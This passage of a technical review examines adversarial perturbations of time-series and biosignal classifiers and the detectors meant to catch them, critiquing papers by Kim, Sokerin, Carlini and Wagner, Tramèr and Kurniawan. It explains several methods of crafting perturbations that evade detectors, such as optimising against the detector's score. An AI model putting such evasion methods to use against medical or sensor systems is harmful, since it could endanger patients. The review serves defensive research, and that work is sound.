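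Averaged over the three classifiers and 55 datasets, the SVM's accuracy was about 86% for FGSM and 82% for BIM in the paper's results table, but 83% and 79% in its text. Kim and colleagues describe detection on these 55 datasets, fewer than half of the archive's 128, as better than chance. If they left out other datasets because detection failed there, the averages are too high for the archive as a whole.

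The averages also hide a very wide range. These are the accuracies for FGSM on some of the datasets:

| Dataset | Signal | Fully connected | Convolutional | Recurrent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OliveOil | food spectrum | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax1 | ECG | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECG5000 | ECG | 86% | 72% | 82% |
| ECG200 | ECG | 68% | 56% | 50% |
| GunPoint | hand movement | 91% | 97% | 96% |
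| ToeSegmentation2 | walking | 68% | 87% | 71% |
| PigArtPressure | arterial blood pressure | 51% | 53% | 51% |
| ShapeletSim | simulated noise with a hidden pattern | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | electricity use | 97% | 66% | 54% |
| InsectEPGSmallTrain | electrical signal from feeding insects | 89% | 51% | 88% |

Detection on the three ECG datasets ranges from chance to perfect, so knowing that a signal is an ECG isn't enough to predict whether the test will work. GunPoint and ToeSegmentation2 are the closest to wearable data, but both record the position of a body part. A wearable measures acceleration, which is rougher than position because it amplifies quick changes.

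### Does smoothness explain the pattern?

We can use smoothness to predict how a perturbation affects sample entropy. Most UCR series have a standard deviation of 1, so the usual tolerance is 0.2. FGSM at ε = 0.1 moves each reading up or down by 0.1. If the signs are independent, the difference between two readings changes by +0.2 a quarter of the time, changes by −0.2 a quarter of the time, and stays the same half the time.

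In a smooth, repetitive series, two stretches that match nearly always match at the next reading, so sample entropy is close to 0. Suppose the two next readings differ by between 0 and 0.2. Widening that difference by 0.2 breaks the match, but shifting it by 0.2 in the other direction keeps the readings within the tolerance. About a quarter of the matches therefore break, and the entropy rises to roughly −ln(0.75), or 0.29. Kim and colleagues plot an example in which BIM raised sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30. The estimate is this close partly by luck, since BIM's signs are not independent and not all of its changes are full size.

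In pure random noise, the same perturbation creates as many matches as it breaks. The entropy stays at about 2.19, so it does not reveal the perturbation. The results at the extremes fit the prediction well. Detection was near chance on ShapeletSim, which is largely simulated noise, and near 100% on the food spectra, which are very smooth curves.

Kim and colleagues found the same effect within a single series. BIM roughly preserved the shape of the clean signal where it swung between 0 and 1, but where it stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, the perturbation raised local variation to more than five times its original level at nearly every point. Because FGSM and BIM apply the same perturbation limit to the whole series, their changes stand out where the clean signal varies little.

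Smoothness doesn't fully explain which perturbations are detected. Arterial pressure follows a regular wave with each heartbeat, yet detection on PigArtPressure was no better than guessing. Detection also depends on which classifier is attacked. On LargeKitchenAppliances, all three columns of the table use the same clean series, attack and ε, but changing the attacked network, and therefore the perturbation, lowers detection accuracy from 97% to 54%.

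There are two plausible reasons for this, neither of which Kim and colleagues tested. The gradient may change sign at almost every reading in one network but only rarely in another. Rare sign changes produce perturbations with long plateaus, which disturb smoothness far less than jagged ones, as the calculation with differences of neighbouring readings showed. Alternatively, the gradient may be exactly zero at many readings, which rounding can cause when a network is very confident. FGSM leaves those readings unchanged, so there is less for a detector to find. A low detection accuracy may therefore mean either that the attack was hard to detect or that it changed very little.

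### An attack designed around the detector

Kim and colleagues then used these weaknesses to design an adaptive attack. They began by checking whether simply changing fewer readings would be enough. One method undid as many of BIM's changes as it could without restoring the correct label. Another, SparseFool, looks for the smallest number of readings that fools the classifier, with no limit on the size of each change. Their example has 128 readings:

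| | Sample entropy | Fluctuation | Readings changed | Detected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.08 | 0.08 | none | n/a |
| BIM | 0.30 | 0.11 | 100% | yes |
| BIM with surplus changes removed | 0.29 | 0.09 | 50.78% | yes |
| SparseFool | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3.12% | yes |
| Trend-adaptive interval attack | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.91% | no |

SparseFool changed only four readings, too few to affect the sample entropy, but the changes were large enough to raise the fluctuation, so the attack could still be detected. On five datasets, detection accuracy averaged 92% for BIM, 84% for BIM with surplus changes removed, and 89% for SparseFool.

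Their own design, the trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA), restrains the perturbation in two ways. A penalty replaces the single limit ε with a local one,

εₜ = ε · σₜ / σ_max

where σₜ is the variation of the clean signal around time t and σ_max is the largest such value in the series. If a quiet stretch varies a tenth as much as the busiest one, the local limit is a tenth of ε. The attack also confines its changes to a few short intervals where the classifier's loss is most sensitive. In the example it changed five readings, and both measures stayed at their clean values to two decimals.

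These are the averages over the datasets that Kim and colleagues report:

| Attacked classifier | Detection accuracy: FGSM | BIM | TIA | Success past the detector: FGSM | BIM | TIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 88% | 87% | 62% | 6.07% | 7.16% | 41.15% |
| Convolutional | 87% | 81% | 64% | 6.17% | 16.19% | 52.86% |
| Recurrent | 85% | 78% | 61% | 6.36% | 15.32% | 44.41% |

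Kim and colleagues also added the two restraints to BIM one at a time. The local limit alone lowered detection accuracy to 66–69%, and perturbing only selected intervals lowered it to 63–65%. Using both lowered it by only another percentage point or two. Most of the drop therefore comes from leaving most of the series untouched, provided the changes stay within ε.

TIA was easier to detect on some datasets than on others. On OliveOil, Fish and StarLightCurves, the SVM still labelled at least 75% of series correctly, and in one case 90%, whichever classifier the attack targeted. Even a small, local change is noticeable in a very smooth signal. On ECG200, the detector's accuracy was poor, but TIA's success rate past the detector was still only 9% to 21%.

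The success figures come from a tougher test than the accuracies for a single attack. Kim and colleagues trained the SVM on FGSM, BIM and TIA examples together, so TIA got past a detector that had been trained on TIA examples. But the paper defines success in two ways. Its formula gives the share of wrong answers among the perturbed series that pass the detector, while its text counts a success only when a series deceives both the detector and the classifier. If the detector stops 60 of 100 perturbed series and 20 of the remaining 40 fool the classifier, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, although only 20% of all the attacks succeeded. The formula also counts series that the classifier would have got wrong without any attack. On one insect dataset, FGSM, BIM and TIA all scored exactly 20% against the convolutional network, which looks more like the network's ordinary error rate than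 the result of three equally good attacks.

### What the attack implies for other detectors

Kim and colleagues designed TIA from an analysis of why older attacks stood out. It defeats one pair of measures without using the detector's output. Detection accuracy might fall below 62% if an attacker included the SVM's score in the objective, or rise if a defender added measures that TIA doesn't preserve.

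Attackers can counter a statistical test by holding the statistics it measures close to their clean values. Belkhouja and Doppa had already shown that an attack can do this for chosen statistics, but theirs ignore the order of the readings, so sample entropy could still change. Sample entropy is harder to include because it counts matches. A tiny change in one reading usually alters no count, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. TIA avoided this problem by making small changes in few places, without computing the entropy during the attack.

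Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar assumed an attacker who doesn't know about their recurrence-plot detector, and left C&W and attacks aimed at the detector for future work. Kim and colleagues didn't test TIA against it, so it is still unclear how well the detector handles any of these attacks. Five altered readings out of 128 would affect about 8% of the cells in a recurrence plot. Opening and closing respond to small local marks of this kind, but the detector then summarises each image in two parameters, so the 92% of cells that are unchanged may hide the effect.

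*Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) cites earlier work to warn that most detectors remain vulnerable to attacks designed to fool them. Kim and colleagues present TIA as a time-series counterpart to a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors. Every new detector therefore needs its own test against an attacker who knows how it works. High accuracy on FGSM and BIM is not enough, since TIA cut detection accuracy by about 20 percentage points under the same perturbation limit of 0.1.

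Each UCR series has a single channel, so these results don't cover checks between sensors. TIA sets its intervals and limits from one channel and has no constraint to keep accelerometer readings consistent with gyroscope readings.

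## Can a trained detector recognise perturbed signals?

Researchers chose sample entropy and fluctuation as measures in advance, and Kim and colleagues evaded detection by leaving both almost unchanged. A trained detector is a neural network that learns from examples how perturbed windows differ from clean ones, so researchers do not have to choose the measures.

### Training on progressively weaker attacks

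The defender makes perturbed copies of clean series by attacking their own classifier, then trains a detector on both the clean and the perturbed series. The detector learns to output a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely x is to be perturbed.

The strength of the training attacks matters. Strong attacks leave obvious marks, and a detector that has learned only those marks will miss weaker attacks. Sokerin and colleagues therefore start with strong attacks and weaken them in stages:

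1. Attack the clean series with a large step size ε and train the detector. Its accuracy is usually close to 100% at this stage.
2. Multiply ε by 0.8, attack the clean series again, and continue training on the clean series and the new copies.
3. Repeat step 2 until the detector's accuracy is no longer above 90%.

Each iFGSM training attack took ten steps. The step size started at 0.03 and fell five to eight times, ending between about 0.01 and 0.005. Every detector was more than 85% accurate on small perturbations.

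Sokerin and colleagues used six UCR datasets and four kinds of classifier: a convolutional network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a state-space model. The detector generally had the same design as the classifier it protected. Two datasets, GunPoint and GunPointMaleVersusFemale, record hand movements, and the other four contain food spectra and electricity use.

### An attack that uses the detector

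The next step was to build the detector into the attack. The attacker maximises

L(f(x), y) − α · log D(x)

L is the classifier's loss, and α sets the weight given to avoiding detection. The second term grows as the detector rates the series more likely to be clean. When α is 1, this term rises from 0.05 at D = 0.95 to 3.0 at D = 0.05.

As in ordinary iFGSM, every step moves each reading up or down by ε, so the detector can affect only the direction. Suppose raising one reading increases L at a rate of 0.3 but lowers −log D at a rate of 0.2. When α = 1, the total is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 and the reading goes up, but when α = 10, the total is 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 and it goes down.

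A variant that needs no α maximises the harmonic mean of the two losses, 2ab / (a + b), where a is L and b is −log D. This weights the gradient of a by 2b² / (a + b)² and the gradient of b by 2a² / (a + b)², so the attack concentrates on whichever loss is smaller. If b is three times as large as a, for example, the classifier's gradient gets nine times the weight of the detector's.

Sokerin and colleagues score the results with three numbers. Efficiency is one minus the classifier's F1 on the attacked series, and concealability is one minus the detector's F1. Successfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, so an attack that always fools the classifier but never the detector scores zero. These are the averages over all 24 combinations of dataset and classifier:

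| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Successfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Smooth gradient method (Pialla and colleagues) | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| iFGSM with detector, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |
| iFGSM with detector, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Adding the detector to the objective made iFGSM far harder to detect but modestly less efficient. The weighted sum beat the smooth gradient method in 18 of the 24 combinations, tied in one and lost in five. Its lead was smaller on hand movements. Its average successfulness was 0.73 against 0.61 on GunPoint, and 0.67 against 0.62 on GunPointMaleVersusFemale.

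The method worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that raises or lowers a randomly chosen reading and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that such random changes leave no pattern for a detector to learn, and add that SimBA needed too many steps against some classifiers. A detector that can't recognise an attack can't guide it either, so this result doesn't mean that SimBA's perturbations are easy to detect.

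### What a concealability of 0.878 means

A concealability of 0.878 corresponds to a detector F1 of 0.122. On balanced data, flagging a random half of the series would give 0.5, so the detector scored far below a coin toss. If t is its true-positive rate and p its false-positive rate, then on balanced data

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + p)

For any p from 0 to 15%, an F1 of 0.122 means that t is about 7%, so the detector missed roughly 93% of the perturbed series. It may not have been worse than chance at telling perturbed series from clean ones, because flagging a random 7% of all series would also give an F1 of about 0.12.

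We should expect such a low score when an attack is optimised against the detector that later scores it. Sokerin and colleagues freeze the detector, use it to steer the attack, and then use it again to measure concealability. They report no test with an independently trained detector, or with one retrained on the concealed examples. They compare their method to generative adversarial networks, but in those networks the detector keeps training against the generator, while theirs stays fixed. A detector with a different design might rely on patterns that the attack did not remove, and a retrained one might find new traces that the attack introduced.

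The attack by Kim and colleagues often evaded a detector trained on examples of it. That is better evidence of concealment than 0.878, although their detector used only two kinds of measure. The smooth gradient method never uses the detector, so its 0.641 doesn't benefit from knowing the detector. That benefit therefore accounts for part of the gap between 0.641 and 0.878.

For each combination, Sokerin and colleagues report the settings and iteration with the highest successfulness, as measured by that same detector. This favours attacks with more settings to try, such as the weighted sum, which had 24 pairs of ε and α. This advantage probably explains little of the gain, since the harmonic mean did equally well without an α.

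Some of the detectors were also weak. Plain iFGSM had a successfulness of 1.0 against the convolutional network on the Coffee dataset, so the detector missed essentially all of the perturbed series, even though plain iFGSM is not designed to evade detection. The staged training may be partly responsible, because each stage replaces the stronger examples with weaker ones. The training attacks took ten steps, while the scored attacks ran for at least 40 unless they reached an efficiency above 0.9 sooner. The scored perturbations may therefore have been much larger than the last ones the detector was trained on.

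### Detectors for brain signals

A detector can also look for signs of an attack inside the classifier. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* takes three methods of this kind from image research. Each computes one number from the last layer of the network:

- Bayesian uncertainty is how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours grow. Perturbed inputs should score higher because more directions lead away from them.
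- The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average, corrected for how the features vary together.

The researchers trained a detector for each method on equal numbers of clean and perturbed windows. One dataset contains signals from 16 people responding to good and bad feedback, and the other contains signals from nine people imagining movements of their hands, feet or tongue. Three networks classified the signals, and every test used a person whose data was excluded from training.

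The results are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC is the chance that a random perturbed window gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing. These are averages of the published figures over both datasets and all the networks:

| Attack | Uncertainty | Dimensionality | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 81% | 88% | 76% |
| PGD | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| C&W | 67% | 82% | 83% |
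| FGSM, black-box | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| C&W, after training on FGSM | 36% | 78% | 82% |

C&W was much harder to detect than PGD using uncertainty, but the Mahalanobis score detected both equally well, even though C&W's perturbations on the feedback dataset had only about a tenth of FGSM's L2 norm. The black-box attack was the hardest to detect, but the comparison is uneven because the white-box tests used only successful attacks, while the black-box tests also included failed ones, which may have left fewer traces.

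The uncertainty detector performed below chance when it was trained on FGSM and tested on C&W. On the feedback data, its AUCs for the three networks were 31%, 23% and 25%. When it was trained on C&W instead, they were 70%, 77% and 75%, each close to 100% minus the earlier figure. Because the detector's only input is a single uncertainty value, it mainly learns whether high or low uncertainty indicates an attack, and the direction was opposite for the two attacks. This is probably because FGSM's full-size step moves a window well past the point where the label changes, so the network is confidently wrong, whereas C&W stops just beyond that point, where the network is still unsure.

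None of these attacks was designed to avoid the detectors. The paper concludes that a classifier need not fully resist strong white-box attacks because detectors recognise them easily, but this holds only if the attacker ignores the detector. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on privacy in brain-computer interfaces, reports that Gunawardena and colleagues later combined detection with training on perturbed examples, which made the interfaces more robust to black-box attacks.

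### Detectors for heart, pulse and glucose data

Research on other body signals mostly addresses cruder tampering. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) trains models to recognise manipulated ECGs, using recordings from 54 people during seven activities. The models learn heartbeat features that are distinctive to one person and persist from sitting to running. Their average accuracy is above 98%, but on tampering strategies that the researchers chose, and the paper's introduction describes no attacker who adapts the tampering to the detector.

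Wiedeman and Wang train several ECG networks to rely on different features, so that a perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Under white-box PGD and smooth attacks, the combined networks estimated their uncertainty better than the alternatives did. A device could treat high uncertainty as a warning, but a fair test would need an attack also designed to keep the uncertainty low.

*Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) proposes checks for a system that identifies the wearer by pulse, using photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures blood flow with light. The watch would vary its LEDs in a random pattern during each four-second window and reveal the pattern only afterwards, so a fake signal prepared in advance would not match. It could also compare the pulse signal with the accelerometer signal, and flag segments that a model cannot reconstruct well. These checks are meant to catch a counterfeit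 pulse, but a small perturbation added to a genuine recording would leave the LED pattern largely intact. The paper treats a full analysis of adversarial robustness as out of scope.

Glucose monitors have had more thorough tests. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a detector checks each reading before a neural network predicts future glucose and an app recommends insulin. The attacker raises normal readings so that the app recommends insulin the patient doesn't need. A detector trained on all 12 patients in one dataset missed many false readings from a patient whose glucose was naturally high, because the false values looked normal for that patient.

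Their remedy is to simulate the attack on every patient, find the group it affects less, and train the detector only on that group's clean and perturbed data. In the glucose dataset, this left three of the 12 patients. Across this dataset and two from hospitals, the method raised the true-positive rate by an average of 16.2% for a black-box attack and 3.93% for white-box attacks, compared with training on all patients' clean data. It also worked better than training on a random group of the same size.

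The size of the gains depends on some unusual choices. Four of the five detectors treat about half of their training data as anomalous. That suits a training set that is half perturbed, but with the same setting, a baseline detector trained only on clean data would flag about half of similar clean readings. In one hospital dataset, the false pacemaker rates were restricted to between 150 and 200 beats a minute, although the highest genuine rate was 130. A rule that flagged every rate above 130 would catch all the false ones without training.

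Elnawawy and colleagues state that their attacker is unaware of the detector and does not try to lower its anomaly score. An earlier paper on the same glucose system, *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), tests three of the same detectors against attacks from the same black-box toolkit.

### What happens when attackers target the detector?

Attackers can perturb the inputs of an anomaly detector just as they can those of a classifier. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) showed in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* that small perturbations of sensor data substantially reduce the performance of leading time-series anomaly detectors. Their data came from aerospace systems, servers and power plants.

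The best-known test of detectors against adaptive attacks, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), used images. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers, as an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows how the defender trained it but has no copy, and one who knows its exact parameters. Even against the attacker who didn't know about them, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

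One of the ten had the same basic design as the detector in the work of Sokerin and colleagues: a separate network trained to tell clean inputs from perturbed ones. On handwritten digits, it labelled 98% of inputs correctly when the C&W attack ignored it. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra label, "perturbed". The score for this label was

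(Z_D(x) + 1) · max Z_F(x)

Z_D is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector flags the input, and max Z_F is the highest score among the ordinary labels. When Z_D is positive, the product exceeds every ordinary score, so the merged classifier outputs "perturbed", and when Z_D is negative, it outputs an ordinary label. The C&W attack then only had to target a wrong ordinary label, and it succeeded every time. The average L2 norm of its perturbations rose from 2.05 to 2.31.

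Another of the ten detectors adds a "perturbed" label to the classifier. Grosse and colleagues claimed in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that their method either detected over 80% of perturbed inputs or forced the attacker to make perturbations more than 150% larger. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack succeeded every time with perturbations only 10% larger. On small colour photographs, both detectors did badly even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them, and catching 70% of perturbed images meant wrongly flagging 40% of clean ones.

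Keeping the detector secret did not protect it, because an attacker can train a similar detector on other data and craft perturbations against it that also fool the original, as in black-box attacks on classifiers.

The choice of loss also matters, so a detector that survives one adaptive attack may fail against a better-designed one. Carlini and Wagner chose a product to keep the scores on a similar scale, and warned that a more obvious formula often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. Sokerin and colleagues saw a similar effect on an electricity-use dataset, where a third way of combining the two losses did badly against most classifiers but worked better than the other two against the recurrent network.

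### Is detecting a perturbation easier than resisting it?

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong, which seems easier than finding the correct label in spite of the perturbation. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. Suppose a classifier with a detector handles a window x robustly up to distance ε. This means that it labels x correctly, and that for every altered window within ε of x it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Anyone can then build a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust up to ε/2. Given an altered window x′ within ε/2 of x, it works like this:

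1. If the detector accepts x′, return the label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all windows within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return that window's label.

The search always finds a window, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The window it finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and x′ is at most ε/2 from x, so the window is at most ε from x. Within that distance, any label the detector accepts is correct.

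Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can serve as a detector up to ε by raising an alarm whenever some window within ε/2 of the input gets a different label. This conversion can reduce accuracy on clean data, because the detector also rejects clean windows that are within ε/2 of a window with a different label.

The proof assumes unlimited computing time for a search that is infeasible for a neural network with thousands of inputs. It also assumes that the distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The L2 and L-infinity norms obey it, but dynamic time warping does not. With squared differences, the warping distance from 0 1 1 to 0 0 1 is 0 and from 0 0 1 to 0 0 3 is 4, yet from 0 1 1 to 0 0 3 it is 5. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a detector guaranteed to catch every perturbation up to a given warping distance.

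Because the search is impractical, the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. The conversion needs no extra training data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim that implies a far more robust classifier than anyone has built is therefore suspect. Tramèr adds up the detector's false-positive rate, its false-negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. If these are 5%, 10% and 5%, they total 20%, so the system is claimed to be robust on at least 80% of inputs. Some classifier should then be able to match that against perturbations half as large.

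The reported results of 12 out of 14 published image detectors would imply classifiers much more robust than the best available. One had a reported accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. The 12 include the original image versions of all three EEG detectors. Most of the 14, like the EEG versions, had been tested only on fixed attacks, so their high scores did not show that they could handle the worst case.

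The results of detectors with a mathematical guarantee cannot be inflated in this way, and they fit the theorem closely. On small colour photographs, the best guaranteed classifier was robust on 39% of images, and the best guaranteed detector was robust on 37% at twice the perturbation size. With current methods, then, letting a system raise an alarm roughly doubles the size of perturbation it can handle.

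In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove a related result that requires neither the computationally intensive search nor a limit on the size of the perturbation. If a second method can correct the classifier's mistakes, a defender can detect attacks by running both and raising an alarm when their answers differ. But their definition also allows the correcting method to raise an alarm instead of answering, so the result doesn't show that detection is as hard as always giving the correct label, which Tramèr's classifier has to do.

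The theorem is much less of an obstacle if the attacker controls only some of the sensors. Suppose a person wears units on the chest, wrist and ankle, and each can recognise the activity by itself. If an attacker alters one unit, comparing it with one other shows that they disagree but not which is wrong. With all three, the two untouched units can outvote the altered one, so the system can correct the error as well as detect it.

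## How well hidden are the attacks tested on wearable motion sensors?

STAR-RL, an attack Kurniawan described in a January 2026 preprint, is based on the idea that noisy sensors hide changes best. Kurniawan divides the sensors in the MHEALTH dataset into "weak" ones (gyroscopes and magnetometers, 12 channels) and "strong" ones (accelerometers and ECG, 11 channels). The attack is meant to make larger changes on the weak sensors, where a detector presumably has to tolerate more variation.

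### How STAR-RL works

STAR-RL is a targeted white-box attack on a recurrent network that labels 94.2% of clean windows correctly. For each activity, Kurniawan targets the wrong activity that the network already gives the highest average probability. Kurniawan reports that this choice can reduce the perturbation needed by up to 40% compared with a randomly chosen target.

A second program, the controller, selects an attack method at each step from four variants of PGD, C&W and iterated FGSM. It also adjusts the size limit and the step size. Kurniawan trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. The reward for each step is the sum of four terms:

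- the rise in the target label's probability
- minus 0.1 times the L2 norm of the latest change to the perturbation
- plus 10 if the window now gets the target label
- plus 0.5 times the stealth score

The stealth score is the share of the perturbation's energy that falls on the weak sensors:

stealth score = (sum of squared changes on weak sensors) / (sum of squared changes on all sensors)

Separately, a mask multiplies each change on a weak sensor by 1.5 and each change on a strong sensor by 0.5.

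The reward does little to steer the controller towards the weak sensors. Raising the score from 52% to 91% adds 0.2 to the reward per step, compared with 10 for success, and an increase of 2 in the L2 norm cancels that gain. The controller also can't choose sensors directly, because its actions set only the method and the sizes. Any strong bias towards the weak sensors therefore has to come from the mask.

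### Does the stealth score show that the attack is hidden?

Kurniawan reports a stealth score of 51.35% and takes it as confirmation that the attack directs its changes to the weak sensors. But those sensors have 12 of the 23 channels, or 52.2%, so an attack that changed every reading equally would score slightly higher. Kurniawan's FGSM baseline, which has no stealth mechanism, appears to change every reading equally. Its mean L2 norm is 32.17, which matches a change of 0.3 to each of the 11,500 readings in a window (0.3 × √11,500).

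The score of 51.35% is also far below what the mask should produce. If the changes are equal before masking, the weak sensors end up with 12 × 1.5² = 27 units of energy and the strong ones with 11 × 0.5² = 2.75, so the score should be 27 / 29.75, or about 91%. Clipping the enlarged changes back to their original size would only lower it to 81%. The mask would produce 51.35% only if almost 90% of the energy fell on the strong sensors beforehand. That is unlikely for PGD and iterated FGSM, whose steps move nearly every reading by the same amount. The mask may have had no effect on the perturbations that Kurniawan measured.

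Comparing the score with and without the stealth mechanism would test this directly. Kurniawan switched the mechanism off but reports only the success rate, which fell from 95.2% to 94.8%, a difference of two windows out of 500. All 500 come from one volunteer, and consecutive windows in the recording share 90% of their readings, so the drop could easily be chance.

The stealth score depends only on where the changes fall, so even a score of 91% would not show that a detector misses the attack. A perturbation that moved the gyroscopes by ten standard deviations and changed nothing else would score 100%. Sokerin and colleagues, by contrast, calculate concealability from a detector's errors. Kurniawan ran no detector on the perturbed windows and lists tests against adaptive defences as future work.

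### How large are the changes?

Kurniawan compared STAR-RL with three standard attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean L2 norm | Typical change per reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 6.0% | 32.17 | 0.30 |
| PGD | 88.6% | 19.74 | 0.18 |
| C&W | 69.0% | 5.32 | 0.05 |
| STAR-RL | 95.2% | 33.66 | 0.31 |

The last column is the norm divided by √11,500, in standard deviations of a channel. STAR-RL's perturbations are the largest of the four, with about 2.9 times the energy of PGD's and 40 times that of C&W's, though Kurniawan calls them moderate in size. The size limits are also generous, with a base of 0.8 standard deviations per reading that rises to 2.0 for the activities hardest to attack. Most tests on the UCR archive used 0.1.

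The norms cover only successful attacks, which puts STAR-RL at a disadvantage because it succeeded on 476 windows and PGD on 443. The 33 extra windows were presumably difficult and needed larger changes, but they can hardly explain the whole difference in norms. If STAR-RL had matched PGD's average on 443 windows, the other 33 would have needed an average norm of about 220, or two standard deviations on every reading, which is close to the most the limits allow. STAR-RL therefore probably made larger changes than PGD in some of the easier windows too.

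In Kurniawan's plot, most of the successful perturbations have a norm below 25, so a minority of much larger ones must be raising the mean. A detector would probably find the larger ones first.

Perturbations are also probably easier to notice during quiet activities. Each channel's standard deviation is calculated across all activities, including running and jumping, so it can be much larger than the variation within a quiet one. If the readings in a window of standing vary by only 0.1 standard deviations, a perturbation of average size has almost ten times their energy. Kim and colleagues found that the changes made by FGSM and BIM stand out in such quiet stretches.

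### Would noisy sensors hide more?

Concentrating the changes on weak sensors could still help hide an attack, even if STAR-RL doesn't achieve it. Suppose a detector divides each change by the noise in its channel before squaring it, and the weak sensors have twice the noise of the strong ones. Energy on a weak sensor then counts a quarter as much as energy on a strong one. Compared with putting all the energy on strong sensors, an even spread leaves the detector with 0.52/4 + 0.48 = 0.61 of the evidence, and a stealth score of 91% leaves it with 0.91/4 + 0.09 = 0.32. Concentration at that level would therefore remove almost half of the evidence that an even spread leaves, but STAR-RL's measured score leaves 0.61, the same as the even spread.

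This benefit depends on the weak sensors being noisier, and Kurniawan gives no measurements of their noise. Kurniawan argues that gyroscope and magnetometer readings naturally vary more, but normalisation removes that difference by giving every channel the same standard deviation. The benefit depends on how much of the variation a detector cannot predict. A magnetometer on a slowly turning wrist may vary a lot but still be easy to predict from one reading to the next.

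Concentrating the perturbation on weak channels can also help a defender. With the same total energy, a stealth score of 91% raises the typical change on a weak channel from 0.31 to 0.41 standard deviations and lowers it on a strong channel to 0.14. A defender who knows this can check the gyroscopes and magnetometers more closely or run a second classifier without them. The second classifier would receive only 9% of the perturbation's energy, so its output would be more likely to differ from the attacked classifier's. A higher stealth score lets the defender remove more of the perturbation this way.

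### Attacks on a single sensor

An attacker may have access to only one sensor. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), another preprint without peer review, tests this case on MHEALTH with a recurrent network much like Kurniawan's. The researchers attacked each of the eight sensors separately and aimed for each of the 12 activities in turn, with up to 50 windows per combination. Their method tries PGD with momentum first and turns to C&W if that fails. It produced the chosen label 96.46% of the time:

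| Altered sensor | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerometer (chest, wrist or ankle) | 97.83% to 99.83% |
| Gyroscope (wrist or ankle) | 96.67% to 99.00% |
| Magnetometer (wrist or ankle) | 91.00% to 95.50% |
| ECG (chest) | 92.33% |

Changing the two ECG channels was usually enough to make the network output whichever activity the attacker wanted, although the other 21 channels still recorded the real movement. The magnetometers, which Kurniawan's method favours, were among the least useful sensors to an attacker, but attacks on them still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

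The researchers describe the perturbations as stealthy because their average L2 norm, 23.1, is 1.7% of the data's range of 1,359.75. This comparison is mistaken because it divides the size of the change to a whole window by the range of a single reading. The figures also conflict with the stated scaling, which gives each channel a range of 1. On that scale, a norm of 23.1 over the 1,500 readings of a three-axis sensor means a typical change of 0.6 per reading, more than half the channel's range.

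The average norm given for PGD, 24.7, is also impossible in any units if the stated limits are right, because a limit of 0.6 per reading allows a norm of at most 0.6 × √1,500 = 23.2. The changes could be small compared with the signal if the researchers worked in raw units, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

The frequencies of the perturbations are better evidence of stealth. Most of their power was below 5 Hz, although on accelerometers it extended to 10 Hz. For repetitive activities, the perturbations followed the rhythm of the movement. Those for cycling, for example, peaked at 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 Hz. The researchers point out that a filter that removes high frequencies would leave most of such a perturbation in place.

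They also call these patterns biomechanically plausible. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the signals from a plausible movement must agree across sensors as well as have the right frequencies.

### Checking one sensor against another

If an attacker alters only one sensor's signal, the others still record the real motion, so comparing the measured rotation with the direction of gravity can expose even a slow, smooth perturbation. Suppose an attacker adds 20 degrees a second to an ankle gyroscope's signal for half a second while the ankle is not turning, which creates a false tilt of 10 degrees. A real tilt of that size would move about 0.17 g of gravity onto a sideways axis of the accelerometer, but the accelerometer shows no such shift.

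The weak sensors STAR-RL chooses happen to include two, the gyroscope and the magnetometer, that could together evade this check. A turn about the vertical axis changes both their readings but not the accelerometer's measurement of gravity, so an attacker who controls both could make them agree on such a turn. STAR-RL does not constrain the two to be consistent, so its changes to one may well contradict its changes to the other.

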